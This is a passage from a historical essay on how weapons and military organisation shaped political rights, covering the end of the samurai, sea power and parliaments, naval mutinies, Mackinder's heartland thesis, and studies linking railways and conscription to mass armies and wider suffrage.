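Japan's warrior class, the samurai, kept its military privileges for much longer, largely because governments protected them. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and warlords soon gave them to large numbers of common foot soldiers, which might have given villagers more leverage. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who came from a humble family and had almost finished uniting the country, ordered farmers to hand over their swords, spears, bows and guns. He argued in the edict that weapons made farmers slow to pay taxes and likely to rebel. Officials enforced it unevenly, and many villages kept guns to scare off boar and deer, but only the samurai kept the legal right to fight. Most samurai moved into castle towns and lived on rice stipends from their lords.

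In 1868 a group of samurai from a few domains overthrew the Tokugawa regime. Samurai stipends took up roughly a third of the new government's revenue. In 1873 the government introduced conscription for men of twenty from every class, exempting those who could pay. Villagers in several regions rioted against it. In 1876 the government banned most samurai from wearing swords and replaced their stipends with bonds that paid much less.

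The largest revolt came in 1877 from Satsuma, a south-western domain that had done much to put the government in power. Saigō Takamori, a former commander of the government's army, led about 13,000 men north, and more joined later. They besieged Kumamoto castle, where a garrison of fewer than 4,000, mostly conscripts, held out for about fifty days until help arrived. The government eventually sent some 60,000 men, who destroyed the last of Saigō's force in September.

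Technology helps to explain why conscripts could win. A farmer with a few months' training and a modern rifle could kill a man who had practised with a sword since childhood. Steamships and telegraph lines brought troops and orders to the south-west quickly, and the government could keep supplying ammunition when the rebels ran short. But samurai could learn modern warfare too. The rebels had rifles and artillery, and relied more on swords as their cartridges ran out. The government also recruited former samurai as policemen to fight the rebels at close quarters.

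Rifles made Japan's samurai replaceable, and the government chose to replace them with conscripts. It could have built its new army from samurai, as some of its members wanted, but it would have had to keep paying a hereditary class whose loyalties often lay with their old domains. Yamagata Aritomo, the chief advocate of conscription, had led units that mixed commoners with samurai in the 1860s, and he knew that commoners could fight. Abolishing the domains in 1871 gave the government the authority to replace the samurai, and a new land tax in 1873 gave it a steadier income to pay for the change.

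The conscripts did not gain the political power that the samurai had held. In 1878 about 260 soldiers of the Imperial Guard mutinied in Tokyo, angry about pay cuts and their meagre rewards for beating Satsuma. The government put the mutiny down within a day and executed more than fifty of the mutineers. When Japan held its first national election in 1890, a tax qualification limited the vote to about 1 per cent of the population.

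## Sailing navies, parliaments and empire

Siege guns helped many rulers against their own nobles. Guns at sea did more to change relations between states, because a warship could close a port but could not collect taxes from an inland village. From about 1500, European shipwrights cut gunports low in the hulls of ocean-going ships. By the late seventeenth century the main navies relied on ships of the line, which were large enough to fight in single file, firing broadsides. A common type in the later eighteenth century had a crew of about 600 and 74 guns, as many as some field armies had. The few governments that could afford a fleet of these ships could use force across oceans. Some historians think their subjects also became freer, because a government that relied on ships had fewer soldiers to use at home.

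### What a fleet was worth

The American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan gave the classic account of sea power in *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* (1890). He used the term to include merchant shipping as well as warships. A country produced goods to exchange, its ships carried them, and its colonies gave those ships trade and safe harbours. The trade trained sailors and brought in taxes, which paid for the fleet that protected that trade. In war, Mahan argued, a navy should keep its strongest ships together and defeat or blockade the enemy's main fleet. The enemy's merchants could then hardly sail, which did more damage than capturing their ships one by one.

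Trade was also easy to tax. Most imports passed through a few harbours, where a small number of officials could inspect them, while a tax on farms needed assessors in every district. Lenders liked customs duties as security because the money came in regularly. A blockade deprived an enemy of its own customs income.

Mahan traced sea power mainly to natural conditions such as a country's position, coastline and population, though he accepted that a government could strengthen or damage it. Engelsberg Ideas' *Ruling the waves* objects that he seems to have based his list on Britain, and that Britain and the United States differ in geography from each other and from every other sea power. It puts money first among the real requirements.

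Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) observe that navies let a country influence politics in more places and farther from home, but that because ships can easily move, others are unsure how long they will stay. A garrison is harder to withdraw, so its presence is a firmer promise or threat.

Modelski and Thompson's *Seapower and Global Politics* (1988) uses data on the major navies from 1494 to 1993, and treats a state as the world's leading power once it had at least half of those navies' largest warships or naval spending. By this measure, Portugal passed the threshold in the early sixteenth century, the Netherlands in the early seventeenth, Britain in the early eighteenth and again in the nineteenth, and the United States in the 1940s. Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) lists 355 ships of the line in five navies in 1689, of which England had 100, or 28 per cent, and France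 had 120. For 1815 it lists 359 in four navies, of which Britain had 214, or 60 per cent.

Such counts depend on what the researcher includes. SafeSeas' *Power at Sea*, which describes a later dataset covering 1865 to 2011, uses tonnage because submarines and aircraft carriers made gun counts less useful. A high share also measures only a state's power relative to other states. Portugal and Britain both passed 50 per cent, though their subjects had very different rights.

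### Hintze's argument

The German historian Otto Hintze explained that difference by the kind of force a state needed. In a lecture in Dresden in February 1906, he argued that states took their shape largely from preparing for war. A state with hostile neighbours on land needed a standing army, one kept even in peacetime. The army needed regular taxes and officials to collect them, and a ruler could use the soldiers against any town or assembly that refused to pay. An island could rely on ships and a part-time militia. Its ruler still needed money for the fleet, but had to get landowners and merchants to agree to provide it.

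Hintze called sea power "a mailed fist, reaching out into the world", and thought it unsuited to fighting an enemy at home. He added that armies kept close ties to the landed nobility, while navies served trade and industry. In the bargaining model set out earlier, a navy gives a ruler more force abroad, but repressing his own people remains as hard as before.

The English historian Christopher Hill made much the same argument about his own country. English nobles lost their private armies, as nobles did on the Continent, but no national standing army replaced them because England didn't need one on its frontiers. Hill thought such an army was even more useful for collecting taxes than for repelling an enemy. He treated England's escape from absolute monarchy and its rise from a second-class power to the leading one as a single problem.

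### How Parliament came to pay for the fleet

A navy could also serve as an excuse to tax without consent. Charles I revived an old levy called ship money in 1634 and extended it from the coast to inland counties the next year. It raised about £200,000 a year at first, which he spent on warships. When a landowner named John Hampden refused to pay, the judges ruled for the king by seven to five. But Charles had no large army to enforce unpopular taxes. A Scottish rebellion forced him to call Parliament in 1640, and Parliament then abolished the levy.

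Two opposite regimes then taught the English to fear armies. In the 1650s Oliver Cromwell, who had helped Parliament defeat the king, put major-generals in charge of the English counties. In the 1680s the Catholic king James II enlarged the army from about 9,000 men to more than 30,000 and camped part of it near London. In 1688 James's Dutch son-in-law, William of Orange, landed with at least 15,000 soldiers while the wind kept the English fleet from stopping him. Many of James's officers deserted, and he fled and lost the throne.

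The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime, or to raise taxes, without Parliament's consent. The Mutiny Act authorised military courts for only a short period, so the government had to ask Parliament to renew it almost every year. Neither law restricted the navy in the same way.

The dispute returned in 1697, when William, now king, wanted to keep a large army after a war with France. John Trenchard and Walter Moyle argued in a pamphlet that a standing army was inconsistent with free government, and that a militia and the fleet could protect an island. Walsh (2018) writes in *The Saxon Republic and Ancient Constitution in the Standing Army Controversy, 1697–1699* that historians usually describe the king's side as moderns, who held that commerce had changed warfare, and his opponents as admirers of the ancient republics. Parliament cut the army in England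 to 7,000 men in 1699 and made William send his Dutch guards home. It allowed him 12,000 more in Ireland, where the Protestant minority depended on soldiers to hold down the Catholic majority.

In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer calculated what Britain's wars cost over the following century. The amounts are in millions of pounds. Spending is for the whole government, and the armed forces took between 61 and 74 per cent of it.

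| War | Yearly spending | Yearly taxes | Debt at the end | Average sailors | Average soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1689–97 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 16.7 | 40,000 | 76,000 |
| 1702–13 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 36.2 | 43,000 | 93,000 |
| 1739–48 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 76.1 | 50,000 | 62,000 |
| 1756–63 | 18.0 | 8.6 | 132.6 | 75,000 | 93,000 |
| 1775–84 | 20.3 | 12.2 | 242.9 | 82,000 | 108,000 |

Loans covered much of the gap between spending and taxes. In 1694 a group of investors lent the government £1.2 million at 8 per cent and received a charter for the Bank of England in return. By the 1750s the government could borrow at about 3 per cent. £1 million a year pays the interest on a debt of £12.5 million at 8 per cent, but on about £33 million at 3 per cent. Investors trusted the loans largely because Parliament, where many of them or their friends sat, had set aside particular taxes to pay the interest.

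Brewer's figures only partly fit Hintze's argument. Britain had more soldiers than sailors in all five wars, though many of them fought overseas and Parliament dismissed most of them at each peace. The state also had considerable power at home. The excise office, which taxed goods made in Britain, grew from about 1,200 employees in 1690 to 4,900 in 1783, and its officers could search a brewer's premises. Much of the money came from taxes on beer, salt, soap and candles. Poor families paid these taxes, although only about one man in six could vote. The fleet gave leverage only to the minority who could grant taxes or lend money.

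Naval spending was still changing the British constitution in the early twentieth century. In 1909 the government wanted to pay for both new battleships and old-age pensions, so its budget raised taxes on high incomes and land. The House of Lords rejected the budget, and in 1911, after two general elections, Parliament took away the Lords' power to block money bills. European states had many more duties than in the eighteenth century, but Michael Mann's *The rise of the modern state* (2010) notes that military activity still absorbed half of state resources in 1910.

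### Absolute monarchies with large fleets

Strong navies existed under rulers who answered to no parliament. In *Iberian Naval Power, 1000-1650*, Mott describes how Spain's Muslim rulers developed a naval organisation in response to Viking raiders, who sacked Lisbon, Seville and Cádiz in 844 with about a hundred longships. France's national assembly, the Estates-General, did not meet between 1615 and 1789. In that period, Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert turned a handful of usable warships into the largest fleet in Europe. Mahan conceded that a capable despot could build a navy faster than a free people, but doubted that the navy would outlast him. France beat the English and Dutch fleets off Beachy Head in 1690, but cut naval spending within a few years because its armies needed the money.

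Hintze could answer that France and Spain also had large armies, which gave their kings a means of coercion that England's kings lacked. On this reading, a fleet lets a safe enough country do without an army that would threaten its liberty, but does not create that liberty. The history of the Dutch Republic supports this view. It had a powerful fleet and a large army, which its military leaders twice used in politics. In 1618 Prince Maurice marched troops into several towns and replaced their councils. In 1650 his nephew William II sent soldiers against Amsterdam, which gave in to some of his demands.

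Portugal is a harder case, because its sea power helped the king to rule without parliament. The crown took a share of the gold shipped from Brazil, and the Portuguese Cortes did not meet between 1698 and 1820. Silver from the Americas helped Spain's kings in a similar way, but to a lesser extent. After the defeat of the Armada in 1588, Philip II had to ask the Cortes of Castile for a new tax to rebuild his forces, and the towns attached conditions to it. Sea power strengthened assemblies where fleets cost the ruler more than they brought him, but overseas income that went directly to the ruler weakened them.

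The naval historian N. A. M. Rodger doubts that absolute power did much to help states build armies or navies. Sweden was poor and had few people and little merchant shipping, yet it had a first-class army and navy by the mid-seventeenth century. Rodger argues that even its warrior king, Gustavus Adolphus, had not mobilised the country by absolutist means, and a regency governed it from 1632 to 1644. Sweden became an absolute monarchy only in the 1680s.

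### Force overseas and the press gang

People in the colonies faced the coercion that a fleet was supposed to make unnecessary. When enslaved people in Jamaica rose in 1760, British warships carried troops around the coast and landed sailors and marines to help crush the revolt. Nobody on a plantation island lived far from the sea, so the navy could act against an internal enemy after all. In the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, steamships towed British sailing warships up Chinese rivers. China had to open five ports, give up Hong Kong and pay 21 million silver dollars.

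Sea power also made it possible to build armies abroad that would have alarmed Parliament at home. By 1857 the East India Company, a British trading firm that had come to rule much of India, employed more than 200,000 Indian soldiers and paid them from Indian taxes. The Indians who supplied the soldiers and the taxes had no vote in Britain or India.

The navy's crews had little freedom. In wartime, press gangs could legally seize seafaring men and force them to serve. J. Ross Dancy's *The Myth of the Press Gang* (2015), which sampled the navy's records, found that only about 16 per cent of the seamen who joined between 1793 and 1801 were pressed. Critics reply that many men volunteered because the press would probably have taken them anyway, and volunteers at least received a bounty.

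### What the sailors won in 1797

In 1797 Britain was at war with France, and the navy had about 120,000 men. Sailors' basic pay had not risen since the 1650s, and a retired commander had not answered their petitions. In April the Channel Fleet at Spithead, the anchorage outside Portsmouth, refused to sail. Sixteen ships each elected two delegates, who met in an admiral's cabin. They kept strict discipline and promised to fight if the French fleet put to sea.

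The crews asked for higher pay, full measures of food, better care for the sick and a chance to "taste the sweets of liberty on shore". They did not ask for votes or for an end to the press gang. Within a month the government had raised an able seaman's pay from 24 shillings to 29 shillings and sixpence every four weeks, about 23 per cent. It also stopped pursers from counting fourteen ounces as a pound, kept paying wounded men and removed dozens of officers the crews disliked. The king pardoned every mutineer. The crews did not get regular shore leave, and the press gangs and flogging continued.

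A second mutiny, at the Nore in the Thames estuary, went much further but won nothing. Its leaders asked for changes to naval law as well as money, and in June they began to stop merchant ships bound for London, which turned the city's merchants against them. The government cut off the mutineers' food and water, removed the buoys that marked the channels and placed troops along the shore. Crews abandoned the mutiny one after another, and the navy hanged about thirty men.

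The Spithead crews had more leverage because they made up the fleet that guarded the Channel, and the government could not replace them in time. Meeting their demands would also cost little compared with the risk of invasion, about £372,000 for the rest of 1797. The sailors at the Nore held their ships but still depended on the land for supplies. Ministers had more to fear from soldiers who might copy the sailors, and they raised the army's pay that year.

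### Kiel, 1918

Steam and steel made sailors more like factory workers. A German battleship of the First World War had a crew of about 1,100, many of them stokers and mechanics from industrial towns. The stokers could stop a coal-burning ship by raking out its fires. After 1916 the German battle fleet spent most of its time in port, where the men ate poor rations while officers nearby ate better ones. The navy shot two leaders of a protest in 1917.

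At the end of October 1918, with Germany already asking for an armistice, the admirals planned a last attack on the British fleet. Crews near Wilhelmshaven refused to go. Stokers on two battleships put out the boiler fires, and the navy arrested hundreds of men and sent one squadron to Kiel. Sailors there demanded the release of their comrades, and shipyard workers joined the protest. On 3 November a patrol fired on a march and killed at least seven people. The next day sailors' and workers' councils controlled Kiel. Soldiers sent to restore order joined them or gave up their weapons. Sailors carried the revolt to other cities by train, and on 9 November the emperor's government fell.

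Defeat had already weakened the German government when the crews started the revolution. Four years of war and the Allied blockade had left Germans hungry, and the generals had admitted that they could not win. The mutineers at Spithead, by contrast, had faced a government that still had a loyal army, money and the support of parliament. The sailors at Kronstadt, a naval base near Petrograd, were in a similar position to the Spithead mutineers when they rose in 1921 against the Bolsheviks, whom they had helped to power in 1917. The Red Army crossed the frozen sea and retook the base less than three weeks after the revolt began.

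### Mackinder and the railways

In *The Geographical Pivot of History*, a paper he read to the Royal Geographical Society, the British geographer Halford Mackinder (1904) argued that four centuries of advantage for sea powers were ending. For about a thousand years before that period, horsemen from the Asian steppe had threatened Europe, India and China. The ocean route around Africa then let Europeans bypass the horsemen and trade or fight along every coast. But ships could not reach some 9 million square miles in the middle of Europe and Asia, because no rivers there led to a usable ocean. Railways could now carry troops and goods across this area, as horses and camels once had. Russian lines already ran 6,000 miles to the Pacific, and Russia had used them to move an army into Manchuria.

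Part of Mackinder's argument was about freight costs. Workers handled sea cargo four times, at the factory, the two ports and the inland warehouse, but rail cargo only twice. A direct railway was therefore cheaper wherever its freight charge was less than the combined cost of the sea freight, the rail freight from the coast and two handlings. For example, if the sea freight cost 4, the rail freight from the coast 5 and each handling 3, the direct railway would be cheaper at any charge below 15. Mackinder concluded that a vast economy would inevitably grow up in the interior, beyond the reach of ocean trade.

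He called this interior the pivot of world politics and Russia the pivot state. If Russia took over the coasts around it, perhaps in alliance with Germany, it could use the continent's resources to build a fleet as well, and "the empire of the world would then be in sight". He did not think Russia was yet a match for the states around it, and he called its single railway line across Siberia precarious.

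Within a fortnight, the Japanese navy attacked the Russian base at Port Arthur, as Butlin points out in *Pivot Imperial Defence Policy*. Japan took the port in January 1905 and destroyed another Russian fleet at Tsushima that May. The railway kept a large Russian army supplied in Manchuria, but Russia still lost the war. During the First World War, the Allied blockade cut Germany and its partners off from overseas supplies. According to the University of Plymouth's *HMS Centurion, WW1 Battleship*, Mackinder wanted the sea powers to organise against a growing threat from the continents, but did not conclude that sea power was waning.

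Mackinder's fear of a single power controlling the continent looked more reasonable in the 1940s, when the Soviet Union did most of the fighting that broke the German army and then dominated eastern Europe. Yet the United States has been the leading naval power ever since. *Expanding the Margins for Success* (2025) stresses that a naval power's strength on land depends on what it can send and sustain at a distance. The heartland concept is also hard to test, partly because the word has more than one meaning in Mackinder's lecture, as Lacoste's critical reading, *The Geographical Pivot of History* (2012), shows.

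The forecast about freight was less accurate. Ships carry more than 80 per cent of world trade by volume, partly because the shipping container removed most of the handling cost on which Mackinder's comparison relied. Marc Levinson reports in *The Box* (2006) that loading loose cargo cost $5.83 a ton in 1956, and the first container ship cut this to about 16 cents. If handling in the example above costs 0.1 instead of 3, the direct train is cheaper only if it charges less than 9.2. IDSA's *Mahan and Mackinder* interprets China's Belt and Road programme of overseas infrastructure as a return of Mackinder's rivalry between land and sea powers, but the programme builds ports as well as railways. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* (2026) cites recent events around the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for the Persian Gulf's oil, as evidence that control of the sea still matters.

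Leo Amery, a journalist who later became a British cabinet minister, made a different objection in the discussion after Mackinder's lecture. He expected aircraft to join ships and railways as a means of transport, and thought that geography would then matter less than industry.

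## Railways, rifles, mass armies and the vote

The railways that impressed Mackinder also let governments keep far more soldiers in the field. France had about 800,000 men under arms in 1812, at the height of Napoleon's power, and more than 5 million in 1918. Britain, Germany and several other countries that raised armies of this size gave many more people the vote at the end of the First World War. Some scholars think soldiers earned the vote by fighting, while others think rulers extended it because they feared revolution.

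### How railways fed an army

Armies cannot easily carry their own food, so until the nineteenth century most fed themselves and their horses from the country they crossed, and local harvests limited their size. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Wagons helped only over short distances. If four horses pull a tonne of supplies and each eats 10 kilograms a day, they will eat the whole load in 25 days, so a wagon that has to return to its depot cannot supply an army more than about twelve days' drive away.

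A train could carry hundreds of tonnes the same distance in a day. In 1859 France made the first major use of railways in war, sending an army to fight Austria in northern Italy. In 1870 Prussia's better railways helped it bring more men to the frontier than France did, and sooner. The telegraph let commanders direct forces spread over hundreds of miles. Rifles that loaded at the rear of the barrel let a soldier fire quickly while lying down, which made each extra conscript more useful.

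Railways also suited a cheap way of raising soldiers, in which a government trained young men for two or three years, sent them home as reservists and recalled them by train when war came. Most great powers had railways before they adopted universal conscription, which gave property owners no exemption and let no one pay a substitute. Austria adopted it in 1868, Russia in 1874, France in 1905 and Britain in 1916. Prussia had done so in 1813, before it had railways, though many well-off Prussians still found ways to avoid service.

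### Thirteen great powers over four centuries

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage measured how much railways mattered. They collected troop numbers for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, counting each country only while it was a great power, so Sweden drops out after 1721 and the United States enters in 1898. All the results here come from their July 2013 working paper, and the figures in the published 2014 article may differ. The table shows averages for the years when these countries were at war.

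| Century | Observations (one country in one year) | Average armed forces | Average military participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 69 | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 152 | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 80 | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 142 | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

The great powers' armed forces grew to more than two and a half times their former size between the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but the ratio of soldiers to population hardly changed because their populations also grew greatly. HistoryNet also lists population growth as a cause of larger armies after 1789. The ratio doubled in the twentieth century, mainly because of the two world wars. Only one of the twenty highest ratios in the data is from an earlier century. It is Sweden's 19 per cent in 1632, which is misleading because many of Sweden's soldiers were foreigners.

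The early figures for army size are rough. The *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* warns that governments had reasons to exaggerate, and it has only five estimates for Spain's army over two centuries. The counts also leave out colonial troops, including the Indian soldiers on whom Britain relied.

### Breaks in 1789, 1859 and 1970

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage first looked for sudden changes at three dates. They chose 1789 for the French Revolution, 1859 for the first major use of railways in war, and 1970 because cruise missiles, which guide themselves to a distant target, were becoming reliable. They compared each country with itself before and after each date, so lasting differences between countries could not explain the result.

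| Date | Change in armed forces in wartime | Change in participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | −24,000 (too small to distinguish from zero) | +0.3 points (too small to distinguish from zero) |
| 1859 | +2.03 million | +2.1 points |
| 1970 | −1.17 million | −2.0 points |

The lack of a change in 1789 is surprising, because historians often date the mass army from the Revolution. In August 1793, with foreign armies invading, France's revolutionary government declared a *levée en masse*, a call-up of the whole nation. Eloranta and Hoffman, in the research review *Cliometric Approaches to War*, write that the wars of this period changed the nature of warfare. The French army did double, from a peak of 364,000 in 1747 to 732,000 in 1794. But the population had grown too, so the participation ratio rose by only about 60 per cent, to 2.7 per cent, and by 1797 it had fallen to 1.4 per cent.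 Napoleon reached 2.7 per cent again in 1812, using conscription that let rich men pay substitutes, but the French ratio in 1918 was six times as high.

The French Revolution may have changed how soldiers fought more than it changed their number. It also brought an early promise of votes in return for military service. In 1793 the revolutionaries adopted a constitution that gave all men the vote, but they never put it into effect.

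The next test used railway length instead of dates. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more men in wartime armies, or 32,000 to 35,000 after allowing for population, income, literacy and democracy. Once the researchers included railways, the jump in army size after 1859 shrank from about 2 million men to 219,000, which could easily be chance. The jump in the participation ratio shrank less, from 2.1 points to 1.2, and remained statistically significant. Track length therefore accounts for the size of armies better than for the share of people who served in them.

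Governments that wanted large armies might have built railways to move them, in which case the armies would have led to the railways. The researchers think this unlikely, because governments that expected war tended to nationalise railways but, with a few exceptions, did not build more of them. In one sample of countries, private companies owned 93 per cent of the track in 1860 and still owned 74 per cent in 1900. The link between railways and army size also appeared in a wider sample of 60 countries. Britain's navy, which had little use for trains, grew by just over 150 per cent between 1813 and 1917, while its army grew by more than 1,200 per cent, though other inventions may also have helped armies more than navies.

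Higher literacy, a rough proxy for national feeling, was associated with larger armies only where railways were extensive. Patriotism may have helped recruit large armies once railways could supply them.

The missile result is much weaker evidence of cause. Countries with cruise missiles had a participation ratio about 1.3 points lower in wartime, but by then they also had nuclear weapons and other ways to strike from a distance. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and France, for example, never faced one that required a mass army. When the researchers left out both world wars, the link with missiles disappeared, while the link with railways mostly held. They also could not rule out that governments bought missiles because they already wanted smaller armies.

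### The vote as a promise to soldiers

A government that needs a million soldiers also needs them to fight hard, which officers cannot easily check during a battle. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) modeled this problem mathematically in *War and Endogenous Democracy*. In their model, an elite can force poor men into the army but has to reward them to make them fight well. It can promise them money raised by taxing the rich, but soldiers know that the elite will have less use for them after years of peace and may then stop paying. The vote is a more credible promise, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, but here the elite fears that soldiers will fight badly rather than that the poor will revolt.

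The elite could also break a promise of votes once it had won the war. Ticchi and Vindigni argue that the elite keeps its promise because another war is most likely soon after the last one, when it still needs its soldiers' trust. By the time peace feels secure, the new voters already have power.

An example with invented numbers shows how the danger of defeat affects the choice. An elite earns 100 a year and looks twenty years ahead. Democracy would cost it 30 a year in taxes, while payments just large enough to satisfy the soldiers would cost 20. It expects the next war in five years if one has just ended, and in fifteen after a long peace. If the elite has broken its promise, the soldiers will not fight, and the enemy will take a share *s* of the elite's income from then on.

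If the elite keeps its promise of votes after a war, it receives 20 × 70 = 1,400. If it breaks the promise, it receives 5 × 100 + 15 × 100 × (1 − *s*), or 2,000 − 1,500*s*. It therefore keeps the promise if *s* is at least 0.4.

The elite also has to keep paying through the long peace. It gets 20 × 80 = 1,600 if it pays and 15 × 100 + 5 × 100 × (1 − *s*), or 2,000 − 500*s*, if it stops, so it keeps paying only if *s* is at least 0.8.

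An elite that would lose at least 80 per cent of its income can therefore promise soldiers money and be believed, and it prefers this because money costs less than democracy. If it would lose between 40 and 80 per cent, soldiers will believe only a promise of the vote. If it would lose less than 40 per cent, they will believe neither promise, and the elite risks defeat.

Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Germany got a welfare state before it got democracy. Prussia had enemies on several sides and no natural borders. It began to abolish serfdom in 1807 and made military service compulsory in 1814. United Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889. Britain and the United States, which the sea protected, extended the vote instead. The explanation is ingenious but hard to test, because they infer the level of danger from geography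 instead of measuring it, and almost any outcome could fit some level of danger.

Soldiers could also gain from taxes on other people. Scheve and Stasavage have argued in separate work that governments raised taxes on the rich during the world wars to compensate those who fought. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, regard this as compatible with the exchange of service for votes. Poor men were risking their lives while some of the rich stayed at home and profited from war contracts, so a heavy tax could look like the rich doing their share. In the United States the top rate of income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. By 1925 Congress had cut it to 25 per cent, the kind of reversal that soldiers fear in Ticchi and Vindigni's model.

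### Soldiers or revolutionaries?

Ingesson and colleagues tested whether conscription led to wider voting. They studied countries around the world from the early nineteenth century onwards, in years when some men still could not vote. Their data contain 1,371 yearly observations and 47 extensions of the franchise to poorer men. Without conscription, the estimated chance of an extension was about 1.5 per cent a year, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3 per cent in peace and 11.9 per cent in war. If those chances stayed the same throughout a four-year war, a country with conscription would have about a 40 per cent chance of an extension, and a country without it about 6 per cent. The difference is large, but the estimates rest on only 47 extensions.

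Ingesson and colleagues also tested whether rulers extended the vote because they feared armed men coming home. If so, reform should be most likely just after a war, and it should include changes such as making governments answer to parliament. They found no link between conscription and broader moves to democracy, even just after wars, and conclude that governments gave men the vote in return for risking their lives. They also found that conscription did not make coups against democracies less likely.

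Britain in 1918 is one of the best examples of such an exchange. Before the war, about two men in five could not vote. The law also required a year's residence, so men who left home to fight could lose their vote. The government introduced conscription in 1916, and two years later the Representation of the People Act gave the vote to nearly all men and many women over 30, raising the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million. But Parliament had already debated a franchise bill in 1912, and by 1918 the Russian Revolution had given it another reason to make concessions.

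Fear of revolution can explain earlier reforms that conscription cannot. When Britain passed the Reform Act of 1832, it was at peace in Europe and had a volunteer army. Lord Grey, the prime minister who passed the act, said the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted riots by farm workers within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies, and found that voters close to the riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831.

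Acemoglu and Robinson based their theory on cases like this one in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested it on twelve western European countries between 1820 and 1938. Because a threat is hard to measure, especially if a concession ends the unrest early, they counted revolutions in other countries, reasoning that both rulers and rebels learn from them. One more revolution somewhere in Europe went with an increase of almost 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a major reform by 75 per cent. If the chance of reform in a normal year is 3 per cent, a revolution abroad would raise it to about 5 per cent.

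The first of these results hardly changed when Aidt and Jensen ended their sample in 1913, so it does not depend on the years around 1918, when war and revolution came together. In a wider sample of up to 21 countries, the link was weaker but remained. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, concluded from worldwide data that the poorer classes had "fought their way into the representative institutions".

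Aidt and Jensen's results do not rule out an effect of war. A year at war was associated with an increase of 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points in the share of people who could vote, though war did not help predict the timing of major reforms. The two explanations can also apply to the same people. The German sailors and soldiers who formed councils in 1918 had served in a mass army and were also threatening revolution. Many were also industrial workers, who could strike for their demands.

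### Women's votes and neutral countries

Hardly any country conscripted women, so they should not have gained the vote if states granted it only in return for military service. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and reforms that gave only women the vote. But Hicks (2013), in *War and the political zeitgeist*, found that in the twentieth century, countries that fought foreign wars were more than twice as likely as others to give women the vote afterwards.

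Work outside the army may explain the difference. When men left for the front, women took over jobs in factories, transport and offices that wartime governments needed done. In 1918 President Woodrow Wilson called women's suffrage essential to winning the war. *The Political Economy of Women's Suffrage and World War I* (Arnsbarger 2023) links a rise of 3.65 percentage points in the share of women in the workforce between 1910 and 1920 to more political support for the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave American women the vote. Przeworski puts more weight on electoral calculation, arguing that parties supported votes for women when they expected to gain from them.

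France's experience weakens the argument that women won the vote through war work. France called up about 8 million men in the First World War, and women kept farms and arms factories running, but the Senate blocked women's suffrage, and women did not get the vote until 1944. Three countries that stayed out of the war acted sooner. Denmark gave women the vote in 1915. The Netherlands extended it to all men in 1917 and to women in 1919, and Sweden's parliament approved universal suffrage in the same period. All three had called up conscripts to guard their borders, but they did not have to fight.

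### Mass armies without lasting democracy

In imperial Germany, the vote gave men only limited power. From 1871 all men over 25 could elect the national parliament, but the emperor appointed the chancellor, and Prussia, by far the largest state, gave more weight to the votes of people who paid more tax. Germany called up about 13 million men during the First World War. At Easter 1917 the emperor promised to reform the Prussian system when the war ended, and Ticchi and Vindigni suggest that he might have kept his word if Germany had won. But Prussian conservatives were still resisting in 1918, and equal voting came only when revolution overthrew the monarchy. The peace treaty limited the new democracy's army to 100,000 volunteers. Hitler brought back conscription in 1935, two years after destroying that democracy.

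About 17 million men served in Nazi Germany's armed forces. The government paid generous allowances to their families, which fits Ticchi and Vindigni's idea that money can replace votes. It also relied on terror, which their model leaves out. Germany executed 48 of its soldiers in the First World War and at least 15,000 in the Second.

Japan gave all men over 25 the vote in 1925, in peacetime and half a century after it had introduced conscription. The same parliament passed a law against groups that opposed the monarchy or private property. In the 1930s army and navy officers came to dominate the government, and by 1940 all the political parties had dissolved themselves. Lasting democracy came only after Japan's defeat, under an American occupation that disbanded the country's armed forces.

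More than 30 million people served in the Soviet forces between 1941 and 1945. They already had the vote under the constitution of 1936, but only one candidate stood for each seat. Many peasants hoped that victory would end collective farming, but Stalin kept the farms, and from 1948 veterans no longer received payments for their medals. Soviet soldiers had good reason to fight hard without any promise from their rulers, because the invaders were killing and enslaving civilians.

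These governments prevented most soldiers from organising politically, as Andreski expected where a large army was under strict control. A lone soldier who refused to fight could be shot, and he had no free party or newspaper to speak for him. The German sailors of 1918 escaped this control because thousands of them refused orders together.

*Coercive Capacity and the Prospects for Democratization* (2012), by Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo, linked more soldiers per head to fewer democratic transitions. They treat the size of the armed forces as a sign of how easily a dictator can suppress opposition. Albertus and Menaldo counted soldiers of all kinds, while Ingesson and colleagues looked at whether a country recruited by force and whether it was at war. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the model of concession and repression, a large army can make repression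 easier in peacetime, but in a major war it can also increase what the ruler would lose if people stopped obeying. A dictator who expects unrest also has reason to recruit more soldiers, so causation may partly run the other way.

### Service as one cause among several

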